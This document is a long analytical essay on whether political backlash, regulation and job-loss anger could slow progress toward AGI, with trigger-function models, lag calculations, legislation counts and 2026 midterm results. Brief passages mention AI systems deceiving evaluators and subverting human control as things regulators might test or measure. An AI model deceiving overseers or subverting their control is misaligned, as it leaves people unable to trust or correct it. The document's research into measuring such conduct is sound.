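Yudkowsky predicted that there would be signs of approaching AGI but no clear alarm, because even experts often cannot tell how close a technology is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright thought that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later the Wright brothers flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Outsiders know less than the leading team, so they would realise even later that a technology was close. At one conference, most of a panel agreed that AGI was far off. Yudkowsky asked the panellists to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years, and only two answered, hesitantly.

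People also discount each new ability once AI has it. AI researchers have long complained that as soon as a computer can do something, nobody calls it AI any more. Yudkowsky thought the discount was partly justified, because nobody knows in advance which tasks require general intelligence, and the first ones computers master tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it mainly showed that chess was easier to automate than it had seemed. Yudkowsky took the program AlphaGo more seriously because it used more general methods to win at Go, but people could still argue that Go was easy too. If voters and politicians treat every advance this way, their concern will rise more slowly than AI's capabilities.

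Yudkowsky concluded that any general panic about AI would be "uncorrelated with real timelines" except by coincidence. Backlash would then be no more likely when AGI was near than when it was decades away. He also doubted that warnings improve institutions much, because a government that has handled a problem very badly is unlikely to handle it well after the next shock.

Barnett saw the fire-alarm argument as part of an older picture in which a small team builds AGI in a basement and the world notices nothing until the end. Large companies with many customers are now building it. Some commenters replied that the basement scenario only illustrated how quickly an AI might become superhuman, and that this could still happen quickly.

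Yudkowsky was right that experts would keep disagreeing. No event has settled their dispute over whether superintelligence could arrive in 2027. But the reaction to Mythos suggests that governments can act without such agreement. Officials responded to what a model could do to computer security, without first having to accept a date for AGI. This weakens the argument that nobody will react, though a government that reacts to hacking may still be unprepared for other dangers.

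### Leicht's homeostatic thesis

Barnett's argument depends on how far AI has advanced, whereas Leicht's *Homeostatic AI Progress* focuses on how fast it is advancing. Leicht argues that AI progress is homeostatic, or self-correcting, because faster progress causes more friction, which then slows progress. The friction comes from strain inside AI companies, customers' demand for compute and public backlash, of which only the backlash is political.

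Rapid growth causes the strain. A research company whose product suddenly becomes popular has to hire marketing, legal and reliability staff, along with managers to supervise them. Its leaders can then give less attention to research, and the culture that produced its breakthroughs may not survive. Leicht considers this the weakest of the three effects.

Customer demand matters because chip factories and power supplies take years to build, so past decisions largely fix how much compute is available today. As AI becomes more useful, more of that compute goes to serving customers and less remains for developing the next model. Leicht doubted that greater efficiency would solve this. If AI agents can work for twice as long and people use them twice as much, they need four times the compute, which a threefold annual fall in price would not fully offset.

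Newer figures weaken that calculation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, conservatively estimates that the compute cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, and cites price falls of up to 13-fold. Leicht can still reply that the savings apply mainly to abilities behind the frontier, and that armies and large companies will pay for the best model available.

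These effects can occur without a law or political pressure, so they belong in the technical part of a forecast, for example as a smaller share of compute going to research as AI use grows. A forecaster who also counted them as regulation would count the same delay twice.

Leicht expects fear and protest when people see AI doing things they thought only humans could do, including their own jobs, and he expects politicians to compete to exploit that reaction. The reaction should be much stronger when change is fast. Machines took over weaving suddenly, and weavers responded with violent uprisings. Farming mechanised slowly enough for workers to move to the cities and find other jobs, and the backlash was milder. But two cases are too few to separate the effect of speed from other differences, such as the weavers' status as skilled craftsmen. Mechanised weaving also spread despite the uprisings,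 so even a violent backlash may not slow adoption.

Leicht compares the thesis to Amontons' first law, which states that friction is proportional to load. If society's reaction were only proportional to the speed of change, a brake would be no more likely in a fast world than in a slow one. However, Leicht also suggests that people tolerate gradual change but not change above a certain pace. Such a threshold would make the reaction grow more than in proportion to speed, as the speed-based brake requires. The main evidence for the threshold is the contrast between weaving and farming.

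Leicht describes four ways the feedback could fail and thinks none of them particularly likely:

- **AI speeds up AI research.** Leicht doubted that this would help much, because companies already had plenty of good engineers and would still run short of compute. METR's estimate that AI is already accelerating progress at Anthropic makes it more plausible. Faster research would not calm the public, but it would leave less time to turn anger into law.
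- **AI removes the bottlenecks.** It might improve chip manufacturing, or help institutions manage the transition so that fewer people suffer. Leicht thinks this would be difficult and slow, but names it as a likely reason if the thesis proves wrong.
- **Companies develop AI without releasing it.** The public would then have less to react to. Leicht expects investors to insist on widespread use before they pay for ever larger projects.
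- **People adopt AI without going through institutions.** Customers can generate an image themselves instead of hiring a graphic designer, for example. Leicht thinks people will want a trusted institution involved when money or health is at stake. This route also leaves the designer out of work, so it avoids institutional delays without removing the cause of backlash.

### Governance as brake and steering

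Genewein and colleagues list deliberate slowdown among the possible obstacles to progress from AGI to superintelligence, alongside technical ones such as a shortage of data. They find it plausible that, as AI's effects become more visible, governments will regulate the pace of AI research as well as the use of AI.

The report describes accidents, backlash and regulation as a coupled system. A serious accident could turn the public against AI, and governments might respond with stricter liability and lower thresholds for intervention. The next large increase in scale could then become politically or commercially impossible, even if companies still had the money and technology for it. Licensing and compulsory evaluations add further points at which a regulator can refuse approval. The report describes this endogenous brake only in words, without a trigger function or probabilities, and treats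 its strength as an open research question.

The report adds that governance can steer AI as well as slow it. Pre-release evaluations and incident-reporting requirements can change what companies build and how carefully they build it, with little effect on speed. Society could therefore react more strongly at every stage, as Barnett expects, without policy slowing AI progress much. Under a rule like the MONITOR Act's, a company that failed to get approval to release a model might still be allowed to use it internally to develop the next one, unless the law restricted that too.

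Regulation meant to steer AI development can also slow it. One of Barnett's commenters thought that catching even the easier cases of deception with current tools would take very onerous tests. If a government required AI systems to pass such tests before release, companies might wait a long time for approval and lose the revenue that pays for further development. The slowdown would be greater if deception proved harder to detect.

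Competition could override society's reaction. Genewein and colleagues argue that states that adopt powerful technologies tend to survive and expand, while those that resist lose influence, whatever the effect on human welfare. If only some countries regulate AI, development may also move to those that don't. The advantage from leading in AI probably grows as AI improves, so the pressure to continue may increase along with the pressure to stop. Whether society becomes more likely to slow AI development would then depend on which pressure grows faster.

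## Writing the brake as a function of capability

To compare the pressure to stop AI with the pressure to continue, a forecaster has to quantify both. For the brake, this requires a trigger function, which gives the probability or strength of a brake for each value of the quantity it responds to. This quantity, called the trigger variable, could be a capability score, a count of incidents or the unemployment rate. The forecaster also has to decide how long the response takes, how much it slows development, and whether it weakens afterwards.

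### Steps, curves and ratchets

The simplest trigger function is a step, with no response below a threshold and the full response above it. The IHME's COVID-19 model switched policies on and off this way. American AI policy already contains a step. Under an executive order, officials use what the Federation of American Scientists describes as a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to select the models they want to see before release.

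Political reactions are rarely so abrupt, so a smooth curve is often more realistic. A common choice is the S-shaped function

hazard = *h* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *C*\*)))

where *C* is capability, *h* is the highest hazard that politics can produce, *C*\* is the capability at which the hazard reaches half of *h*, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. With *h* = 0.4 a year, *C*\* = 0.5 and *k* = 10, the yearly hazard is about 0.05 at a capability of 0.3, 0.2 at 0.5 and 0.35 at 0.7. A very large *k* turns the curve back into a step.

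A ratchet never loosens, because the response depends on the highest value the trigger variable has ever reached. For example, a law passed after a year of bad accidents stays just as strict when the accidents stop. Capability hardly ever falls, so a ratchet on capability behaves much like a step or a curve. The difference between a ratchet and these other forms is large when the trigger is incidents, unemployment or public concern, which rise and fall. AI policy has not behaved like a ratchet so far, since President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI while models were still improving.

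### Whether the response comes in time

Suppose again that capability rises evenly from 0 today to 1 at AGI, over *T* = 3 years in the fast world and 12 in the slow one. A response that begins at capability *C*\* begins after *C*\* × *T* years. If it then takes *L* years to slow development, it arrives before AGI only if

(1 − *C*\*) × *T* > *L*

If a response begins halfway to AGI (*C*\* = 0.5) and has a two-year lag, it takes effect half a year after AGI in the fast world, where 1.5 years remain at the halfway point. In the slow world, six years remain, so it takes effect four years before AGI. For a response with this lag to take effect before AGI, *C*\* must be below one third in the fast world and below five sixths in the slow world.

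The condition is harder to meet if progress accelerates. If capability rises with the square of time, the second half of the gain takes only 29% of the total time, about 11 months in the fast world. The response would then have to begin at a capability of about 0.11.

The three brakes compared earlier took effect immediately. If a brake instead takes effect *L* years after the response starts, it arrives before AGI only if the response starts in the first *T* − *L* years, so the hazard adds up over a shorter period.

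| Brake | Fast world, no lag | Fast world, 2-year lag | Slow world, no lag | Slow world, 2-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based | 14% | 5% | 45% | 39% |
| Capability-based | 39% | 15% | 39% | 34% |
| Speed-based | 39% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

Because of the lag, most brakes in the fast world come too late, while few in the slow world do. Without the lag, the capability-based brake was equally likely in both worlds, but with it, the brake is more than twice as likely to arrive in time in the slow world. The speed-based brake is still more likely to arrive in time in the fast world, but if the lag exceeds 2.4 years, it becomes more likely to do so in the slow world. A society can therefore react much more strongly to fast progress than to slow progress and still be less likely to slow it in time.

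This assumes that the lag is the same in both worlds, although an alarmed government might act faster. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that institutions take years to understand and respond to a technology, and may not speed up when AI does, but that rapid progress could also spur policymakers to act or push them into hasty restrictions. The lag would have to shrink in proportion to *T*, from two years to six months, to cancel the fast world's disadvantage completely.

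### Strength and decay

A brake that meets the timing condition may still delay AGI only slightly. Let *s* be the share by which it cuts the speed of progress. If *R* years of progress remain when the brake takes effect, that progress takes *R*/(1 − *s*) years instead. In the slow-world example, four years remain, so a brake that halves the speed delays AGI by four years. In the fast world, a response that begins at *C*\* = 0.25 takes effect after 2.75 years, when only three months remain, so the same brake delays AGI by three months. A complete stop at any point before AGI would delay it for as long as the stop lasted.

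The growth rates in the report by Genewein and colleagues give a rough value of *s* for one possible law. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 11.25. A law that froze the physical compute in the largest training runs would leave only the threefold gain from algorithms. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, progress would continue at ln 3/ln 11.25, or about 45%, of its former speed, so *s* would be about 0.55. It would be higher if finding better algorithms also requires more compute, and lower if companies could train elsewhere.

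Brakes can also weaken over time, as companies find ways around a rule, public interest fades or a new government repeals it. If a brake starts at strength *s* and weakens exponentially at rate *δ* per year, the total delay it causes is at most *s*/*δ* years. A brake that at first halves the speed of progress, but loses half its strength every two years, has *δ* = 0.35 and can delay AGI by at most 1.4 years. In the slow-world example, it would delay AGI by 1.2 years instead of four. A forecast may therefore depend as much on whether opponents can weaken a law as on whether it passes.

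### A feedback model of pausing AI

*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (2026), by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, describes a model that includes most of these parts. They built it at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, where the original plan was to map routes to an international treaty pausing AI development. A system dynamics model represents a system as stocks, which are quantities that accumulate, and flows that raise or lower them, so that a computer can simulate how the system changes over time.

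The model has three layers. The reality layer contains the technical and market forces behind AI development. These feed into the perception layer, which covers present harms and expected future ones. Perception feeds into the response layer, where public concern, activism and industry influence shape regulation. Regulation then limits growth in the reality layer.

There are four main feedback processes:

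- Capabilities feed on themselves, because each advance improves research tools and attracts investment.
- Safety research also benefits from better AI, but has to control systems that are becoming more powerful.
- Advancing capabilities cause harm and loss of control, which increase public grievance and lead to regulation that limits capabilities.
- Activists speed up the conversion of harm into regulation, and companies with an interest in continuing obstruct it.

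Every quantity in the model runs from 0 to 1. A capability of 1 means full AGI, at which point many of the model's assumptions stop holding. The model replaces individual accidents with a smooth "incident rate", although its builders acknowledge that the harms that anger people are often headline events at unpredictable times. It therefore cannot show how much it matters whether a serious accident happens early or late.

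WillPetillo and colleagues emphasise that every step from capability to regulation involves some loss and delay. Experts may be alarmed but too defeatist to speak up, or they may lack whistleblower protection. Voluntary commitments by companies can make binding rules look unnecessary. Companies can also narrow the meaning of "safety" to minor problems, which absorbs political pressure without reducing the main risk. If a rule limits compute, developers may get around it by spreading training across many sites.

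Losses multiply along the chain, and delays add up. If there were five steps and each passed on 70% of the pressure after six months, 17% would reach the end after two and a half years. That delay alone would leave almost no time in the fast world. But a step can also amplify the pressure, for example if the public treats an accident as a sign of worse to come, or if politicians do more than voters ask. If one of the five steps increased the pressure by half, 36% would get through. WillPetillo and colleagues similarly think that modest transparency laws could be important, because they might speed up the government's response to a later incident.

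### When the limiter wins

Their main mathematical result comes from a smaller model with two quantities, a capacity that feeds on itself and a limiter that tries to catch up. They state the result in words, but a simple pair of equations reproduces it. Let *K* be capacity, *M* the limiter and *G* = *K* − *M* the gap between them. Capacity grows at *a* times the gap and the limiter at *b* times the gap:

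d*K*/d*t* = *a* × *G*

d*M*/d*t* = *b* × *G*

Subtracting one equation from the other gives d*G*/d*t* = (*a* − *b*) × *G*, so the gap changes exponentially at rate *a* − *b*. If *b* is below *a*, the gap widens and capacity grows exponentially. If they are equal, the gap stays constant and capacity grows linearly. If *b* is above *a*, the gap shrinks toward zero and capacity levels off at its starting value plus *a* × *G*(0)/(*b* − *a*), where *G*(0) is the initial gap.

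For example, let capacity start at 1 and the limiter at 0, with *a* = 0.5 a year.

| *b* | Outcome | Capacity after 4 years | After 8 years | After 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Explodes | 4.4 | 13.8 | 39.2 |
| 0.5 | Grows linearly | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | Levels off | 1.86 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

WillPetillo and colleagues note that everything else, such as the initial capacity, changes only the scale of the graph, not its shape. But an AGI forecast depends on the scale. If AGI corresponds to a capacity of 1.8, it arrives after 1.3 years when capacity explodes, 1.6 years when it grows linearly and 3.2 years when it levels off. Keeping capacity below 1.8 permanently would require *b* to be at least 1.125, more than twice *a*.

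These equations also assume that the limiter responds immediately. If it does not respond for the first two years, capacity reaches 2.7, above the level of 2 at which an immediate response would have stopped its growth.

WillPetillo and colleagues did not run a sensitivity analysis, which would have shown which results hold up when the parameters change. They cite limited time and software, and call this analysis the natural next step. While building the model, they also revised its logic when it produced outcomes they found implausible, so the simulations are not independent evidence about what will happen. They regard the causal diagram as the main product, and the simulation mostly as a check that the diagram is consistent.

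*Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) models how public trust in the AI that governments use and controversies about it affect each other. In this model, a scandal of any size changes the current level of trust, but whether trust recovers depends on the parameters for how the system responds. If backlash against frontier AI worked the same way, a single shocking event would produce a lasting brake only if it also changed how institutions react. Few models could test this. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, finds that existing models of AI development and regulation neglect the social context.

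### Data on triggers

Capability is the trigger variable with the most data, thanks to benchmarks, but Chan and colleagues warn that benchmark scores may not reflect how far AI has automated real research. They propose better measures, such as how researchers spend their time, how much of a company's research budget goes on compute instead of staff, and how often AI systems subvert human control. Outsiders can estimate some of these, including the number of researchers and the uses of compute, from public sources. Companies would have to supply most of the others, and might share some only with auditors or governments. A forecaster could therefore choose the right trigger variable and still be unable to observe it, as with the classified cyber benchmark.

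### What drives AI legislation

Data on the political response are easier to find but harder to interpret. According to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, but enacted only 14.

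Such counts depend on what qualifies as an AI bill. For 2025, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson et al., 2026) analysed 386 state bills, while *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) counted 1,136. States enacted 136 of the bills Hayden counted, and only 26 of those directly regulated AI companies. A model calibrated on all AI bills would mostly describe laws that do nothing to slow frontier development.

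The AI bills that pass most easily are the least likely to slow AI progress. Denford and colleagues found that 39% of bills on responsible governance, such as those setting up oversight of government operations, had passed by October 2025, compared with 15.5% of bills on transparency and trust. Bills tended not to pass in states with few technology businesses or skilled workers, perhaps because legislators had few experts to consult. They also tended not to pass in rich, Democratic-leaning states, where Denford and colleagues suspect that powerful technology companies resisted them. If these guesses are right, a strong technology industry gives a state the expertise to regulate AI but can also block the regulation.

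Expertise inside government may help states pass AI regulation. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts 31 states with committees that study AI policy, and cites earlier research in which such states were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. This doesn't show that the committees caused the laws, since a state that already wants to regulate AI has more reason to set up a committee.

Economic distress seems to have held back state AI bills, whereas a model of backlash would assume that it helps them. *Investigating the Politics and Content of U.S. State Artificial Intelligence Legislation* measures how far AI bills advanced, from introduction to the governor's signature. Bills got less far when unemployment (a coefficient of −0.387) or inflation (−1.495) was high. The data end in 2022, when AI had caused hardly any of the unemployment, so they are poor evidence about how politicians would react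 to job losses that voters blamed on AI. They do suggest that a forecaster should check whether higher overall unemployment makes regulation more or less likely before using it as a trigger.

### How long it takes

Lags here are measured from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Italy's data protection authority blocked the service about four months later, using existing privacy law. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply after 32 months. The table adds two other responses and, for each lag, gives the highest capability at which a response could begin and still arrive before AGI.

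| Response | Lag | Highest *C*\*, fast world | Highest *C*\*, slow world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy blocks ChatGPT | 4 months | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| China's generative AI rules take effect | 8.5 months | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Biden signs the executive order | 11 months | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models apply | 32 months | 0.11 | 0.78 |

Even the European figure understates how long the process took, because the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 51 months before those rules applied. With a lag that long, a response in the fast world would have had to begin before today. The quickest governments mostly used powers they already had. But none of their measures clearly slowed the development of frontier AI, and Italy lifted its block after about a month, so they may be poor evidence of how long a real brake would take.

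Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress moves too slowly for AI. Passing a law can take several years, he writes, and in that time AI can go from a toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks early policy actions are at least a year behind. Amodei has an interest in which rules Congress adopts, but experts outside the AI companies are also pessimistic. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of European AI policy experts, 81% thought AI was likely to outpace governments' capacity to regulate it over the next ten years. 82% chose "neutral" or "unlikely" when asked whether governments would significantly restrict larger models for safety reasons in the next few years. The survey predates Mythos and the change in American policy that followed.

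### Why the record cannot fix the parameters

An S-shaped trigger function with a lag, a strength and a rate of decay has six parameters, and the United States provides little data for estimating them. A visible jump in capability has changed the politics of AI there perhaps twice, with ChatGPT and Mythos, and no federal law slows frontier development. If the hazard of such a law had been constant since ChatGPT, four years without one would rule out, at the usual 95% level, only hazards above 0.75 a year, which is a 53% chance of at least one law each year. Even three such laws in four years would be compatible with any hazard from about 0.15 to 2.2 a year.

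We also can't tell from the record whether the threshold is high or the lag is long. ChatGPT may have set off a response that takes six years, in which case a brake would arrive in late 2028. Mythos may have set off one that takes two years, in which case it would arrive in spring 2028. Or nothing may have crossed the threshold yet. All three accounts are consistent with the absence of a law so far. If the lag is the problem, a faster legislative process would help, but if the threshold is high, politicians need more convincing evidence.

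Comparing the fifty states can show which political conditions favour a law, but not how its chances depend on capability, because all the states faced the same models at the same time. Capability, media attention, lobbying and the number of users have all risen together over time, so any of them could explain a trend in legislation.

### What ranges and signs can establish

A forecaster who cannot estimate the parameters can still run the model over every plausible combination. Suppose *C*\* ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 and the lag from six months to four years, with all values equally likely. The response then arrives before AGI in 29% of combinations in the fast world and 95% in the slow one. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges, but under any ranges the response is at least as likely to be in time in the slow world, because any threshold and lag that produce a timely response in the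 fast world also produce one in the slow world. That would stop being true only if governments responded faster, or at a lower capability, when progress was fast.

A shorter lag also helps in both worlds. Cutting it from two years to six months raises the highest workable *C*\* from 0.33 to 0.83 in the fast world, but only from 0.83 to 0.96 in the slow one. This supports the advice of LawAI, a legal research institute, that governments should avoid overregulating now but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they might need later. This preparation makes little difference to whether a brake arrives in time if AGI is many years away, but if it is three years away, a government that waits for proof of danger before drafting a law will probably be too late.

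## Job losses as a trigger for political brakes

Unemployment looks like a good trigger variable for a policy brake, because governments publish it every month and voters notice it in their own lives. But job losses can delay AGI only if five things happen in turn:

1. AI puts people out of work or stops employers from hiring them.
2. People blame AI, rather than the economy or their employer.
3. The blame changes how they vote.
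4. Politicians respond.
5. The response slows the development of frontier AI, instead of only compensating workers or limiting how employers use it.

Public anger over job losses can lead to new laws that do not slow AI progress. For example, a government that responds to unemployment with retraining and higher benefits may satisfy voters without delaying AGI.

### The labour market so far

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September alone (Lichtenberg, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, 2026), so companies have cited AI as the reason for roughly 0.3% of layoffs.

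The true effect could be larger than Goldman's count, which leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that companies never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. In June the bank's model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. Young people seem to bear most of the loss. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, cites a Stanford study, which found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been.

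But companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, notes that there is still little evidence of productivity gains at work, and that one analytics company found that AI users worked 90 minutes longer each day than other people.

The monthly figures swing too much to be a useful trigger variable. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October, though AI had not become less capable over the summer. A forecaster who relied on this series would have concluded that the pressure had almost disappeared just before an election in which candidates of both parties campaigned on AI.

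### Waiting for a recession

Goldman's economists expect AI to displace up to 9% of American workers during the transition, mostly when the economy is weak. They found that companies have tended to delay automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers*). The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards.

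If AI follows this pattern, job losses will depend on the business cycle as well as on capability. Suppose a recession has a 15% chance of starting in any year. The chance of at least one before AGI is then 39% in the fast world, where AGI is three years away, and 86% in the slow world, where it is twelve. Political brakes that only a recession could trigger would therefore be much more likely in the slow world, however strongly people reacted to the layoffs.

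Goldman does not forecast a recession in 2027 and expects the current job market, where companies hire and fire little, to last another year. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Both could be right, since that milestone concerns what AI can do inside one company. If so, mass unemployment would begin after the period when a political brake could have mattered most.

Earlier machines replaced particular tasks, whereas an AI that could do a whole job might displace people even without a recession. Companies may be slow to use it, though. The political writer Richard Hanania, whom Lichtenberg quotes, lists eight reasons why a manager might keep staff whose work AI can do, including having people to boss around and someone to share the blame when things go wrong. Keeping these workers would delay layoffs but not AI progress, so AI could be more advanced by the time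 the public reacted.

### Who gets the blame

Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, a 2025 essay, predicted that in a weak labour market many people would blame AI for all job losses, even if it had caused only a small part of them. Backlash would then be stronger than expected from the number of workers AI had actually displaced. The prediction remains untested, because hiring has been weak but layoffs have stayed near record lows. A graduate whose applications go unanswered can only guess whom to blame, unlike a worker whose employer says it dismissed them because of AI.

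Spending on AI can also lead to job losses, even where AI doesn't do the work. Companies that are short of cash for chips cut staff to free up money. Andy Challenger, whose firm compiles the monthly count of job cuts, said in April that AI is taking the money for jobs even if it is not replacing the jobs themselves. These losses depend on how much companies invest in AI, so they could continue even if AI stopped improving.

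The surveys do not show that the people most at risk of losing work to AI are the most hostile to it. *What is Work For?* (2026), a study of about 5,700 people in four countries, got different results depending on how it measured exposure to AI. When people rated how likely AI was to replace them in their own job, greater exposure could go with a more favourable view of AI's political impact. When they rated harm to jobs across their industry, people who value work for its own sake took a more negative view in all four countries. One possible reason for the favourable views is that people who expect AI to take over their tasks often already use it and like it. The national unemployment rate might therefore predict backlash better than a count of workers in exposed occupations.

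*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found strong support for regulating AI in all seven countries it surveyed, with no significant difference between occupations. The researchers take this to mean that everyone worries about jobs. But people could equally want regulation for other reasons, since support was higher among those who saw AI as a serious risk.

### Whether a warning is enough

The expectation of job losses might trigger a political response in time, even if the losses themselves come late. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this by giving people different forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's summary, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses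 to occur or how much they supported government responses such as retraining.

The experiment is weaker evidence against a political brake than it appears. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the survey of 2,440 American adults took place in March 2024, when far fewer people had seen AI do anything like their own work. Reading one forecast is also different from hearing the same warning for years. And because support for retraining is not the same as support for slowing AI, the results could have missed people whom the forecast persuaded to want a pause.

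An older study, *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022), surveyed workers in Spain about policies that compensate people for technological change and policies that prevent it. Workers who worried about technology were no more likely than others to demand compensation, but they did prefer to slow the change down. Most of the workers thought new technology had improved their workplace, so this was a minority view. If workers respond to AI in the same way, politicians who offer only benefits and retraining will not satisfy those who are most worried.

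Events since then suggest that warnings can have some effect. In 2026, American politicians campaigned on AI job losses while the four-week average of new unemployment claims was the lowest on record. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) describes a panel at which the campaign adviser Andrew Mamo recalled young union members in Michigan who feared that AI would eliminate the careers they had just begun. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor, thought that AI executives' warnings about jobs had added to the anxiety.

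Warnings of job losses can also lose their effect. In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. A year and a half later, unemployment is 4.0%. The period he gave runs until 2030, but if unemployment stays low, voters may pay less attention to the next warning, even if that one is right.

### What machine-breakers achieved

In the Swing riots of 1830, English farm workers destroyed threshing machines, which had taken over much of their winter work, and set fire to barns and haystacks. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage Against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements to find out which parishes had the machines and compared their locations with records of about 3,000 incidents. Riots were roughly twice as likely where farmers had adopted the machines.

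Farmers might have bought the machines in places that were already prone to unrest, so Caprettini and Voth used the share of heavy soil in each parish to isolate the machines' effect. Heavy soil suits wheat, the crop that early machines threshed best, so it affected who bought the machines but had no other obvious connection with unrest. The machines still appeared to be an important cause of the riots. Their effect was weaker where workers could find other jobs and stronger where the enclosure of common land had made them poorer.

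The Swing riots slowed the spread of threshing machines. The government hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia, but Hobsbawm and Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on the old scale. The Luddites, textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, achieved much less. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, the government sent in the army, and mechanisation continued.

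One likely reason for the difference is that farm labour was cheap, so many farmers lost little by giving up their machines, while a textile manufacturer who did so would lose business to competitors. AI companies are much closer to the manufacturer's position. The rioters also attacked machines already in use and did not stop engineers from designing better ones. Even the successful case is therefore evidence that protest can slow adoption, but weak evidence about whether it can slow development.

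People who lose their jobs to machines can vote in modern democracies, but they may not vote to slow automation. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Those more exposed to automation were more likely to support radical-right parties, whose main promises concerned immigration and national identity. Automation changed how people voted without becoming an election issue, and the parties that gained had no mandate to slow it.

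### AI in the 2026 midterms

AI became an election issue in the United States in November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) says that candidates from both parties campaigned on AI-related job losses, electricity bills that people linked to data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins.

Estimates of AI's influence on the vote depend on the question asked. Mills reports that only 1% of respondents in one post-election poll said AI had driven their vote, the least common answer. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Both results can be true, because someone can care about AI and still vote mainly on prices. Neither figure separates fear of unemployment from anger about electricity bills, so they can't show how much job losses mattered.

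*Reason's It was a data center election after all* (2026) gives another reason for caution, reporting that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. The magazine's explanation is that Republican candidates had also turned against data centres, so opposition no longer set anyone apart.

The election result was mostly due to causes other than AI. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarises a column by the journalist Casey Newton, lists high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption as reasons voters punished Republicans, along with discontent over the government's support for AI. The Democrats would probably have won without AI, but it is more likely to affect what they do with their majority, because large parts of the public now want a crackdown. The two-step approach suits this case, treating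 the election as partly chance and the law that follows as partly a response to AI.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, agrees that AI did not decide most people's votes, but expects the election result to determine what happens to AI. Hashim predicts that Congress will pass a strong law on frontier models in the first few months of 2027, though President Trump could still veto it. The prediction does not depend on unemployment rising.

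### Why the anger landed on data centres

Local voters could act more directly, through 41 ballot measures on data centres across 10 states. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have supported them. Reason reports 39 wins.

More than half of the measures were in Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio communities that banned data centres outright and four that banned those using more than 25 megawatts. The largest AI sites need about a gigawatt, 40 times that limit. Voters in one Wisconsin community gave themselves a say over any development costing more than $450 million.

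Opposition extends well beyond these places. In an October university poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centre construction. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities across the country, including most Republicans, did not want a data centre in their community. Democrats who took hard lines on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). The new governor of Texas had promised an immediate moratorium.

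Most of this opposition to data centres is about electricity prices, water, noise and land. But Persily thought that wider anxiety about AI also influenced how people saw the buildings. In focus groups, people called them "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Voters who fear for their jobs may well be able to vote on a local data centre, even though they can't vote on whether an AI company trains its next model.

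Hyperdimensional predicted in 2025 that opposition to AI would increasingly target data centres and that some states would introduce laws against them. Data centre construction may therefore trigger political backlash. Companies build more when AI advances quickly, and more neighbours then object, so this kind of backlash should grow with the speed of progress even if AI causes no unemployment.

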